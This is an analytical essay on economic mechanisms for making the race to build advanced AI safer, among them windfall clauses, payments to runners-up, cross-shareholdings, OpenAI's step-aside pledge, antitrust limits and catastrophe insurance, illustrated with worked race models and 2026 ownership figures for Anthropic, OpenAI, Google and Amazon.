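If developers pledge the whole prize, first and second place are worth the same, so nobody has a reason to race. Safety is complete, and everyone receives 1 − g, where g is the donation enmity. Signing is worthwhile if 1 − g is at least what a developer could expect without the clause. In the paper's base case, with the figures used above, a developer could expect 0.58 without it, so developers would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.42. Bova and colleagues call this maximum the donation enmity limit and give it as 0.4.

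The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because developers have less to lose by giving up the race as it stands. The table applies the formula to four races with a maximum capability of 2. The last column shows what the limit would be if the race carried no danger.

| Developers | Enmity | Average risk without a clause | Donation enmity limit | Limit if the race were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
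| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 32% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 | 0.40 |

More than half of each limit is unrelated to safety, because developers who dislike losing would give something up to make losing less painful even in a safe race. More competitors also make losing more likely. The rest of each limit comes from the danger of the race. With three or more developers, the limit exceeds the enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they liked the causes less than a rival's victory.

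These figures describe an early clause, which developers sign before they know who is ahead. They sign a late clause after learning each other's capabilities, and it can be smaller because they know how much is needed. In the invented race, the leader does best with the two-thirds pledge, the lowest that gives full safety. The leader would sign at any donation enmity up to 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without a clause. This limit is 0.71 when s is 0.4.

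Bova and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that firms would rarely want to leave an early clause once they learned their positions. This holds only for close races. A leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity would be completely safe without a clause, so it would only lose by having one. More than half the races in the base case have such a leader. When Bova and colleagues average the late limit over all gaps, they assign these races a limit of 0.5, although the leader would not willingly pledge anything.

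With half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.25, the leader would prefer no clause whenever the gap exceeds about 0.44, which it does in 61 percent of the races. A clause agreed early must therefore be a contract the leader cannot cancel, because the uncertainty that made it attractive will later disappear.

### Holdouts, broken promises and unwelcome causes

A developer does best if its rival signs and it does not. It keeps the whole prize if it wins, and if it loses, it still benefits from the rival's donation and from a safer race. In the base case, with half the prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.25, both developers' expected payoffs depend on whether each one signs.

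| | The rival signs | The rival does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| This developer signs | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| This developer does not sign | 0.658 | 0.578 |

Staying out is better whatever the rival does, so neither signs and both end up with 0.578. Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A developer then gets 0.648 by signing if its rival also signs, and 0.578 by staying out, so it signs. But this requirement gives every competitor a veto, including one that cares little about safety. The contract also doesn't cover later entrants, who could race for the whole prize.

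Sharing the gains also depends on the winner actually paying, which the AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted would happen. In *jan leike on the windfall clause* (Leike 2020), he argued that a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. That overstates the incentive under the proposed brackets. In the 2060 economy of the earlier example, such a firm would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying, though that is still an enormous legal budget. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry and hope that careful drafting and monitoring will close most loopholes, but they concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a firm determined to break its word.

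Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the clause during the race. If developers expect only an even chance of payment, a pledge of half the prize has the same effect as a pledge of a quarter. The average risk in the base case then rises from 14 percent to 19 percent.

Developers' opinion of the causes affects whether they sign more than how safely they race. With half the prize pledged, the average risk is 12 percent if developers value the donations as much as their own profits, and 16 percent if they dislike the donations as much as a rival's victory. Their expected payoff is 0.77 if they value the donations that much, but 0.53 if they dislike them that much. Without a clause it would be 0.58, so developers who dislike the donations that much would refuse to sign.

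The effect also depends on who chooses the causes. The model assumes that winner and loser value the donations equally, as they might if an independent body spent the money. But the winner might instead choose the causes, value its own gifts as highly as profit, and support causes that the loser dislikes as much as the winner's victory. First place would then still be worth 1 and second place 0.5, so the clause would change nothing.

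A pledge of money can share only the part of the prize that is money. Bova and colleagues treat the prize as profits, market share or economic power and assume that the winner can divide it. But a laboratory's leaders may want scientific fame or influence over how AI develops, and a government may want military superiority. If money made up half the prize, and rivals minded losing the other half as much as losing the money, pledging all the money would do no more than pledging half the prize does in the base case. Such a pledge therefore suits commercial rivals better than rival states.

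### Paying the runner-up

The winner could pay its rival directly instead of giving to charity. In the invented race, the leader reaches full safety if it promises the runner-up one sixth of the prize, provided the money is worth as much to the runner-up as to the leader. First place is then worth 0.83 and second place 0.67. A donation has to be four times as large, two thirds of the prize, to produce the same payoffs. Donations benefit both developers, so much of the money does not narrow the difference between them, whereas a direct payment lowers the winner's payoff and raises the runner-up's.

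Rivals who are exactly level need to share much more. Tan finds that an equal split would eliminate the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which states deploy a dangerous system at an expected loss. Giving the follower a smaller share may leave much of that range in place. The earlier figures were a deployment cost of 10, an even chance of safety and a loss of 100 in a disaster. With those figures, if the leader gives the follower 30 percent of the prize, leading beats following once the prize exceeds 50, but deployment has a positive expected value only above about 171. The range disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45 percent.

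Tan suggests using the windfall clause to guarantee the second mover some benefit. But the clause sends the money to good causes, so the second mover benefits only to the extent that it cares about those causes.

The same difference appears in Gan's model of three laboratories, where a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percent. If the laboratories agreed to split half the commercial prize equally, the required reduction would fall to 4.5 percent. If they gave that half to causes they did not value, it would fall only to about 5.8 percent, because the part they still competed for would be a larger share of what they had left. Both figures are far above the 0.25 percent required under a common rule on speed. None of these models include two possible problems with direct payments. Rivals who agree to divide their profits may break competition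 law, and money for second place may attract new racers.

### Sharing the prize and sharing safety research

Lower enmity also helps in a model with a very different structure. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a cautious version or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. The powerful version improves its chance of coming first but raises the risk of a disaster that would also hit its rival. A state that keeps learning eventually masters the technology and can use it without danger.

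Most quantities in this model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Enmity is the exception, because higher enmity never lowers the risk in the safest equilibrium. A state that is behind but still capable gambles on its most powerful version when enmity is high, and waits until it has caught up when enmity is moderate.

Safety research reduces risk less dependably. Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but may also lead a state to use it instead of the cautious version. In one example with low enmity, two states that have drawn level avoid the powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Lowering that chance from 22 to 18 percent makes them switch to the powerful version, and the total risk rises. Under high enmity, states are more likely to be using the powerful version already, so making it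 safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the lower the enmity, the larger a safety advance must be to reduce the risk.

Prize sharing lowers effective enmity, so it can make small safety advances less useful or even harmful. To see how strong this effect can be in the invented race, suppose again that a published discovery halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution.

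| | Without the discovery | With the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 60% | 40% |
| Half the prize pledged | 30% | 40% |

The discovery lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points without a pledge, but raises it by 10 points with one. Under the pledge alone, the leader could hold its precautions at 0.7 because the runner-up expected 0.44 whether it overtook or stayed behind. The discovery makes overtaking less dangerous. At the same level of precaution, the runner-up can now expect 0.66 from overtaking and only 0.53 from staying behind, so it overtakes and precautions start falling again.

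Without a pledge, a discovery reduces the risk if it removes more than a quarter of the danger at each level of precaution. With half the prize pledged, it has to remove more than five eighths. A larger pledge can prevent the reversal. If the developers pledged about 84 percent of the prize, the leader could take full precautions even after the discovery.

In the table, the race with a pledge is never more dangerous than the race without one, so these results are no reason to avoid prize sharing. They are a reason to consider how large a safety advance is before publishing it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back partial results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. Holding back has a drawback if a developer is already using the dangerous version, because the delay leaves that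 developer exposed.

The reversal in the invented race is so large partly because the best performer always wins, which makes developers respond to a discovery as strongly as possible. In Gan's model, a head start makes winning more likely but not certain, and faster racing cancels only about a third of the benefit of more productive safety research.

### Pledges and proposals in 2026

Legal work on the original clause has stalled. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* opened a series of essays on whether the clause could be enforced in common law countries. The writer shelved the project in 2023, according to a note on a later instalment, *England & Wales & Windfalls*.

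Proposals to share AI wealth have moved from profits to company stock. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund within the company if its stockholders approved, Boston 25 News reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Anthropic said this would bring the portion of its stock dedicated to the "public good" to roughly 20 percent. The company had not yet decided how the fund would work or explained in detail whom it would support.

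OpenAI's leaders have proposed that each leading American developer give 5 percent of its equity to a public fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. Finance.ua, in *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*, adds that it is unclear whether the other developers would agree.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, and in June 2026 he announced a bill for a one-time transfer of 50 percent of the largest AI companies' stock to a public fund, according to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?*. President Trump also spoke that month of asking AI executives to give something back to the public, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*.

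Unlike a windfall clause, a gift of 5 percent of a company's shares reduces the value left to the remaining owners by 5 percent whether the company finishes first or second. Because the loss is proportional, it leaves the company's choice of safety unchanged. Anthropic's pledge may do a great deal of good, but on its own it gives Anthropic little reason to race less.

A common fund is closer to the clause, because the money reaches the same causes whoever wins. If it worked like a pledge of the same size, and developers had the donation enmity of 0.25 assumed above, a 5 percent contribution from every developer would lower the average risk in the base case only from 23 to 22 percent. A 20 percent contribution would lower it to just under 20 percent, and the 50 percent that Sanders proposes would lower it to about 14 percent.

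His plan would also be compulsory, so no American company it covered could refuse to take part. The fund would own half of each of these companies, so it would have no financial reason to want one to take business from another.

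## Owning shares in a rival

Private shareholders, like the public fund that Sanders proposes, can own shares in several competing developers. Two developers can hold stakes in each other, the same investors can buy into both, or the companies can merge. The losing side then receives part of the winner's profits without anyone having to give money to charity.

### Profits and control

In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, O'Brien and Salop (2000) distinguish financial interest, which is a right to part of a company's profits, from corporate control, which is the power to influence its decisions. Shareholders often hold the two in different proportions. Companies sell shares without votes, and founders can keep most of the votes while being entitled to a small part of the profits.

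A financial interest in a rival helps only if the runner-up holds it. A runner-up that owns part of the leader gains something by staying behind, even if its shares carry no votes. If the leader owns part of the runner-up instead, overtaking is as attractive to the runner-up's other owners as before. They keep a smaller fraction of what it earns, but that fraction is the same in first place as in second.

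If either the leader or the runner-up controlled the other, the contest between them would be over. The leader could order the runner-up not to overtake, or the runner-up could order the leader to drop back, and then win itself with full precautions. But the controlled company's other shareholders would have good reason to sue.

### Reciprocal stakes in the race

Suppose the owners of two developers exchange some of their shares. Each side now receives a fraction σ of the other developer's outcome and keeps 1 − σ of its own. If no disaster occurs, the two places are worth

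winner: (1 − σ) + σ(1 − e) = 1 − σe

loser: (1 − σ)(1 − e) + σ = 1 − (1 − σ)e.

The difference between them is e(1 − 2σ). Dividing it by the winner's payoff gives

effective enmity = e(1 − 2σ)/(1 − σe).

In the invented race, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a 25 percent share exchange makes first place worth 0.875 and second place 0.625. Effective enmity falls to about 0.29, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 30 percent. A pledge of half the prize produced the same payoffs when developers had a donation enmity of 0.25. The average risk over many races therefore falls as much as it did under that pledge, from 23 to 14 percent.

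In the invented race, exchanging one third of shares is enough for full safety. At one half, both sides hold the same shares, so neither has a reason to race, whatever the gap or level of enmity between them. Close rivals need to exchange nearly half to reach full safety. With a gap of 0.02, exchanging 25 percent raises the leader's safety only from 0.04 to 0.07, and full safety takes about 48 percent.

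The same percentage stake puts less weight on the rival's profit if the company itself, rather than its owner, holds the shares. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) compares ownership arrangements by the weight a company puts on a dollar of its rival's profit relative to a dollar of its own. An owner with 75 percent of one company and 25 percent of the other gives the rival's profit a weight of one third. A company that holds 25 percent of its rival gives the rival's profit a weight of only one quarter, because the company still counts its own profit in full.

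If the shares carry votes and each company's managers serve all their shareholders in proportion to their shares, the weight rises to 0.6. This is because the managers then also consider the outside owner, who has most of his money in the rival. The table shows the invented race with these weights.

| Arrangement | Weight on the rival's profit | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
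| No stakes | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Each company holds 25% of the other, without votes | 0.25 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The owners exchange 25%, without votes | 0.33 | 0.7 | 30% |
| The owners exchange 25%, with votes | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Merger | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A merger ends competition only between the companies that merge. If the leader absorbs the runner-up, the developer in third place becomes its nearest rival, and the wider gap makes the race safer. A merger of two trailing developers can narrow the gap and make the race more dangerous if the combined company is more capable than either was alone. If the gap narrowed from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

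### Research that rivals can copy

People who own parts of two developers also benefit when one learns from the other. López and Vives model companies that sell the same product and do research to lower their costs. Some of each company's findings spill over to its rivals. When little spills over, more overlap in ownership reduces research, because the research mainly takes business from companies with the same owners. When a lot spills over, more overlap increases both research and output. At levels in between, it increases research but reduces output.

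Safety research that rivals can copy belongs at the high end of this range. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $8 million to the laboratory that does it and $8 million to the rival that copies it. A laboratory that considers only itself would lose $2 million, so it doesn't start. An owner with 75 percent of the laboratory and 25 percent of the rival loses $1.5 million on the laboratory and gains $2 million on the rival, so the project goes ahead.

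The result is reversed for a capability project that costs $10 million and takes $12 million of business from the rival. The laboratory alone would gain $2 million, but the same owner would gain $1.5 million on its shares in the laboratory and lose $3 million on its shares in the rival. Overlapping ownership could therefore move money from capability research to safety research if the capability findings stay secret. If the capability findings leak too, overlapping ownership could encourage both kinds of research.

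There are two reasons for caution. López and Vives expect benefits mainly in markets that are not too concentrated, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. Safety research can also make disaster more likely. After a 25 percent share exchange, the discovery that halves the danger would raise the chance of disaster in the invented race from 30 to 40 percent, as it did under the pledge.

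### Whether common investors soften competition

Most of the evidence concerns large asset managers that own shares in several competing companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu applied Salop and O'Brien's framework to US airlines, according to NYSBA's *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019). López and Vives report that, in this study, tickets on the average route cost up to 10 percent more than they would with no overlapping ownership. Research on banks had similar results.

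Managers' pay may be one way a fund with a small stake in every airline could raise fares, even if it never discusses them with anyone. López and Vives cite work by Anton and colleagues, who found that companies in industries with more common ownership tie managers' pay less closely to outperforming rivals. A similar change at AI laboratories would weaken managers' personal motive to be first, without any instruction from shareholders.

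O’Brien, one of the main critics, helped to invent the framework. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O’Brien, 2019) argues that the empirical work is "not well tethered to economic theory" and that nobody has settled how ownership turns into control. The usual index of common ownership is also a problem, because it combines shareholdings with the companies' market shares, which respond to many of the same things as prices, such as costs and demand. The index can therefore be linked to high fares even if the shareholders didn't cause them.

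Regulators have still taken the possibility seriously. López and Vives note that the European Commission, in its decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont, treated common shareholding among agrochemical companies as a sign of weaker competition in innovation. Competition in innovation is closer to the AI race than air fares are, but the Commission inferred the effect and did not measure it. The airline study, even if correct, found a modest effect on prices and did not examine precautions.

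### Who owns whom in 2026

After Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both also sell their own AI models, Amazon's Nova and Google's Gemini. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes such stakes as hedges on the owners' internal AI work. In the race model, a hedge against losing lowers enmity.

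If Google were the runner-up in the invented race and Anthropic the leader, a 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.49 and lower the chance of disaster from 60 to 51 percent. Amazon also holds notes that would bring its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted all of them, but an ownership cap currently prevents that. A stake of that size would lower the chance of disaster to 41 percent. But if Anthropic were behind Google, neither stake would affect Anthropic's decision to overtake.

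The stakes are small compared with the companies that hold them. At the offering price, Amazon's was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. That is roughly 6 percent of the market value of Amazon and 4 percent of that of Alphabet, Google's parent, based on the 16 November values in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Alphabet's shareholders therefore depend far more on Google's own business than on its stake in Anthropic. Even so, Google still loses 13.4 cents through that stake for each dollar of profit it takes from Anthropic.

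Commercial ties add to a shareholder's financial interest in a rival. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, most of them run by its competitors, and the cloud providers keep a fee. Google therefore earns something when one of its cloud customers chooses Anthropic's model, Claude, over Gemini. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033. It owes that money whether or not it uses the computing power, so the commitment gives Google a reason to want Anthropic to stay solvent but little further reason to want Claude to sell well.

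The investments also fund the race. Google put about $10 billion into Anthropic at the time of the public offering, whereas an exchange of existing shares gives neither developer new money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. In the invented race, if money like this helped a trailing developer narrow the gap from 0.2 to 0.15, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. That drop would outweigh the benefit of a 13.4 percent stake, which wouldn't restrain a trailing developer that somebody else owns.

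Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It held 27 percent of OpenAI according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), though new funding rounds may have changed the figure. In November 2025 it committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, according to Caproasia, and it bought more shares alongside the public offering. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Amazon and Alphabet as the only disclosed holders of more than 5 percent of Anthropic, so Microsoft's total stake is below that. On these figures, Microsoft gains 27 cents and loses less than 5 cents when OpenAI takes a dollar of profit from Anthropic, so a common investor with stakes this unequal still has a financial reason to favour one company.

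Nvidia is another investor in Anthropic, but it sells the chips that the racing developers use. Slower development would reduce its sales, so its shareholding is a poor reason to expect restraint.

Control is the larger obstacle, because the investors with money in both Anthropic and OpenAI do not set the pace at either company. The Amazon and Google shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and its seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation with 26 percent of the company, not Microsoft, appoints the board. The foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A holding that large gives it a strong financial reason to prefer that OpenAI wins.

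Google comes closest to what the mechanism requires, because its managers decide how hard to push Gemini and its shareholders profit from Anthropic. But its stake in Anthropic is well below the 50 percent required for full safety in the invented race, and Google could sell that stake before trying to overtake Anthropic.

### A promise to step aside, and shares for everyone

OpenAI's charter goes beyond sharing profits by committing OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The arrangement resembles a merger, except that OpenAI would help the other project without necessarily owning any of it.

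In the invented race, both developers would gain if the runner-up kept such a promise. But once the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could gain more by breaking it, since overtaking would be worth 0.79 to it and second place only 0.5. Paying the runner-up 0.3 of the prize only if it steps aside would remove this temptation and still leave the leader with 0.7. The charter leaves all such terms to case-by-case agreements.

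Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI's charter does not define which projects qualify or when one of them is close. OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's values and prospects itself, which would be hardest to do fairly in a close race, when OpenAI also had a good chance of winning.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a plan to spread ownership much more widely. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival powers. Each share could carry the same right to profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class, and the classes with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Bostrom suggests that owning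 part of the leading company may make rivals somewhat less willing to race. He offers the plan without strong conviction, as an option to compare with others, and notes that the present system already approximates it.

One of his illustrative limits would let a single country own up to 20 percent. If a rival state were the runner-up in the invented race and owned that much of the leader, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 45 percent. It would fall only to 53 percent if half of what the state hoped to win was money and the other half was military power, which pays no dividends. The calculation also assumes that the state's government owns the shares. If its citizens own them instead, their dividends may count for little in a military decision.

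In the version with a single company, governments could subsidise it, restrict its competitors and let it buy them. In the invented race, a company with a lead of 0.5 could take full precautions whoever owned it, so much of the gain in safety would come from the lead rather than the shares. Rival states might respond by spending more to catch up. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

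### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat price fixing and similar agreements as illegal whatever their effects, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Safety does not automatically count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers needed a ban on competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work.

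Developers can often cooperate on safety while competing for the same customers, for example by testing each other's models or exchanging accident reports, and this makes such cooperation easier to defend. Felstead notes that a federal law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already places qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limits the damages that participants may have to pay. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect developers who agreed to pause together. The charter's promise has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and a court might see the result as an agreement to restrict output.

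Uncertainty about the law can deter even lawful cooperation. The American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a request from Anthropic for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. New guidelines could resolve much of this uncertainty for testing and research.

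They would do less for an agreement to pool profits, which makes the race safer only by weakening the motive to compete, and the more it weakens that motive, the stronger the legal case against it. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had set prices jointly and pooled their profits, partly because the pooling reduced their incentive to compete.

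Shareholdings face a looser test. López and Vives explain that American law makes an exception for stakes held "solely for investment", but regulators can challenge a holding that substantially lessens competition. A small stake without votes is therefore fairly safe legally, but it also does little to slow a race. A stake large enough to make Google hold back against Anthropic would invite a challenge because it would lessen competition. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

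Under Bostrom's single-company plan, the American government might waive antitrust enforcement. Felstead proposes a narrower change that would permit temporary limits on output, subject to review, if developers can show that the limits reduce a specific risk. Neither change would clearly cover competitors who remain separate and divide their profits. Such competitors would probably need their own exemption, like the one Congress passed for struggling newspapers in 1970, a year after the Tucson ruling.

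## Insuring a developer against its own losses

Pledges and shareholdings narrow the difference in payoff between finishing first and second. Insurance instead covers part of a developer's losses if the race ends in disaster. This could create moral hazard, where the developer takes less care because it would bear less of the loss. Whether that happens depends largely on how much of the developer's behavior the insurer can observe.

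### When insurance replaces prevention

Ehrlich and Becker (1972) separated precautions that make a loss smaller, such as a sprinkler, from precautions that make it less likely, such as sound wiring. Insurance tends to replace sprinklers, because a payout also reduces what the owner loses in a fire. It need not replace sound wiring, because sound wiring can also make the insurance cheaper.

The blog Healthcare Economist summarises the argument. If the chance of a loss is p, the fair price of insurance is p/(1 − p) for each dollar the owner receives after a loss, net of the premium. At a 20 percent chance of loss, that dollar costs 25 cents. At 10 percent, it costs about 11 cents, so an owner who makes a loss less likely pays less for the same cover. But if the insurer cannot see the owner's efforts, the price stays the same whatever he does. Insurance then mainly makes a loss less painful,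 and owners usually do less to prevent one.

The safety level in the race is a probability, so it resembles the wiring. Insurance could make developers more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, Shavell (1979) analysed two cases, one where insurers can observe how much care a policyholder takes and one where they cannot. The standard remedy when they cannot is partial cover, such as a policy with a deductible. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) extended the analysis to people who have to compensate those they harm. He concluded that insurance changes their incentives but does not undermine the liability system, at least if insurers compete perfectly and cost nothing to run.

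In *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, Danzon (1985) observed that American physicians typically had almost complete cover, although the theory predicts that insurers would leave them with part of the loss. Her explanation is that courts make mistakes about negligence, so doctors also want protection against wrong verdicts and legal costs. If a doctor paid part of each judgment, the insurer would lose less in court and so have less reason to pay for a good defence. An AI developer might want full cover for the same reasons, since courts have little experience with accidents caused by AI.

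### A cushion in the race

Suppose each developer has the disaster cushion c without paying for it, as with a government bailout. The runner-up can then expect

overtaking: (s − Δ) + (1 − s + Δ)c

staying behind: s(1 − e) + (1 − s)c.

The two are equal when es = (1 − c)Δ, so the leader's safety becomes

s = (1 − c)Δ/e.

In the invented race, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a cushion of 0.3 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.28. The chance of disaster rises from 60 to 72 percent.

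The leader never has to cut its precautions below Δ, because even a runner-up with no precautions can then only tie. In the invented race, the leader reaches this minimum of 0.2 when the cushion is 0.5. At that point a disaster leaves the runner-up as well off as a safe second place would, and a larger cushion makes the race no more dangerous.

Only the runner-up's insurance affects safety. Insured or not, the leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, as long as it prefers victory to disaster. Insuring only the leader therefore leaves safety at 0.4, while insuring only the runner-up lowers it to 0.28. In this game, a government that promised to rescue its national champion would do no harm if the champion was ahead, but would make the race more dangerous if it was behind.

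A cushion also works against prize sharing. The table adds the cushion of 0.3 to the 25 percent share exchange from the previous section.

| | No cushion | Cushion of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No shares exchanged | 60% | 72% |
| Owners exchange 25% | 30% | 54% |

With both arrangements in place, the leader's safety is 0.46. The cushion raises the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points without the exchange and by 24 points with it. The exchange halves what the runner-up gains by overtaking, so any change in the runner-up's fear of disaster has twice the effect. A cushion of 0.375 would cancel the benefit of the exchange and return the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

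### Paying for the cushion

An insurer charges for its coverage, unlike a government that bails out a company. A fair premium equals the expected payout, which is the chance of disaster times c. Suppose both developers pay in advance and the insurer sees every change in their precautions.

When the leader's safety is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent and the runner-up pays a premium of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the runner-up overtakes by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent and the premium to 0.24. The extra 0.06 cancels what the cushion would save the runner-up on the added danger, so the leader's safety returns to 0.4.

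If the premium does not depend on safety, the runner-up pays the same amount whether or not it overtakes, so the premium does not affect its choice and safety stays at 0.28. Even at a fair price, both developers would be worse off than without insurance. The leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.28, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.14. If the premium reflected half of each change in danger, safety would rise to 0.34. Partial cover that halved the cushion would have the same effect.

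While the runner-up stays behind, its chance of suffering a disaster depends on the leader's precautions. To charge the runner-up a fair premium, the insurer therefore has to monitor the leader too, even though it may not cover the leader.

At best, then, a fair premium offsets the harm done by cushioning the developer's losses. Trout makes the same point about insurance in general, arguing that it can reduce harm only where something else has already made people too careless. He finds several such causes in the AI industry, including safety research that competitors can copy, a shared reputation that one accident could ruin, and the race for market share.

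Overconfidence is another, and here his case for insurance is fairly strong. The company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, whereas an insurer with its own money at stake has reason to make an independent estimate. Premiums also give today's managers a reason to care about a rare disaster that will probably happen after they have left, because a higher premium reduces this year's profit.

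Insurance is a weaker remedy for the race itself, because a runner-up that insures its own losses at a fair premium has the same gain from overtaking, es, as before.

### What an insurer would have to see

A real insurer cannot directly measure how safe a developer is. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, suggests that if checks are superficial, developers might focus on precautions that are easy to display, such as tests against only the most obvious attacks, and release more capable systems sooner because someone else would bear part of the loss. It also expects that insurers in a hurry would rely on a company's revenue, its sector and a basic checklist.

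Two laboratories might then receive the same rating even though only one tests its models rigorously and releases them in stages. Suppose fair premiums would be $10 million for the careful laboratory and $30 million for the careless one, but both pay $20 million. The careful laboratory subsidises its rival by $10 million, and neither would lower its premium by taking more care.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, published on the Institute for Law and AI's website, is more hopeful. Insurers can hire experts to attack a live AI system and find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Nuclear insurers also had very little data in the 1970s, yet they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That was the right order of magnitude, while the latest US government report at the time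 had estimated one per 20,000 years.

One good estimate isn't conclusive, because AI systems change much faster than reactors did. Trout concedes that insurers may learn little about the next systems from experience with today's. He also finds that insurers handle unforeseen dangers badly. Many had not priced in a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 or the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. He therefore wants insurers to work through imagined catastrophes.

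The specialised insurer that Trout favours would have a few very large policies, so it could afford to study each client and could not safely wait for claims to show whether its prices were right. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate attention. He also wants clear liability that does not depend on proof of negligence. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety, and lawyers reduce what the client owes without reducing the harm.

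The evidence he collects from other industries mostly fits these conditions. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more pollution, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced accidents. In a study of American drivers, those who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. But these drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so careless drivers might respond differently.

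Trout's proposed law follows from the same conditions. It would require the few most advanced developers to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover against specific catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. The cover would have to come from a financially strong outside insurer, not a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive leaves the whole loss inside the corporate group, so it neither cushions the loss nor provides an independent check.

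Trout thinks a law that covered many companies with small policies would achieve much less, because insurers would spend little effort on each. His employer stands to gain from a mandate, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefits he expects.

He also argues that crude premiums would help. Even if insurers could see only a company's size, its sector and how widely it deployed its systems, they would charge more for more activity, which would discourage some of it. In the invented race, crude premiums help only if the winner pays more than the loser. Suppose both developers have the cushion of 0.3 and pay the same basic premium, but the one that deploys its system pays a surcharge of 6 percent of the prize, however careful it has been. The leader's safety then rises from 0.28 back to 0.4, because the surcharge makes first place less attractive to the runner-up, as prize sharing does.

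### Competition between insurers

An insurer that makes its clients safer may not profit from doing so, because a competitor that spent nothing on prevention can then offer those clients a lower premium. In new markets, insurers may also charge too little at first to win customers and collect data on claims. Trout adds that insurers have less leverage to demand safety measures when they are competing hard for business.

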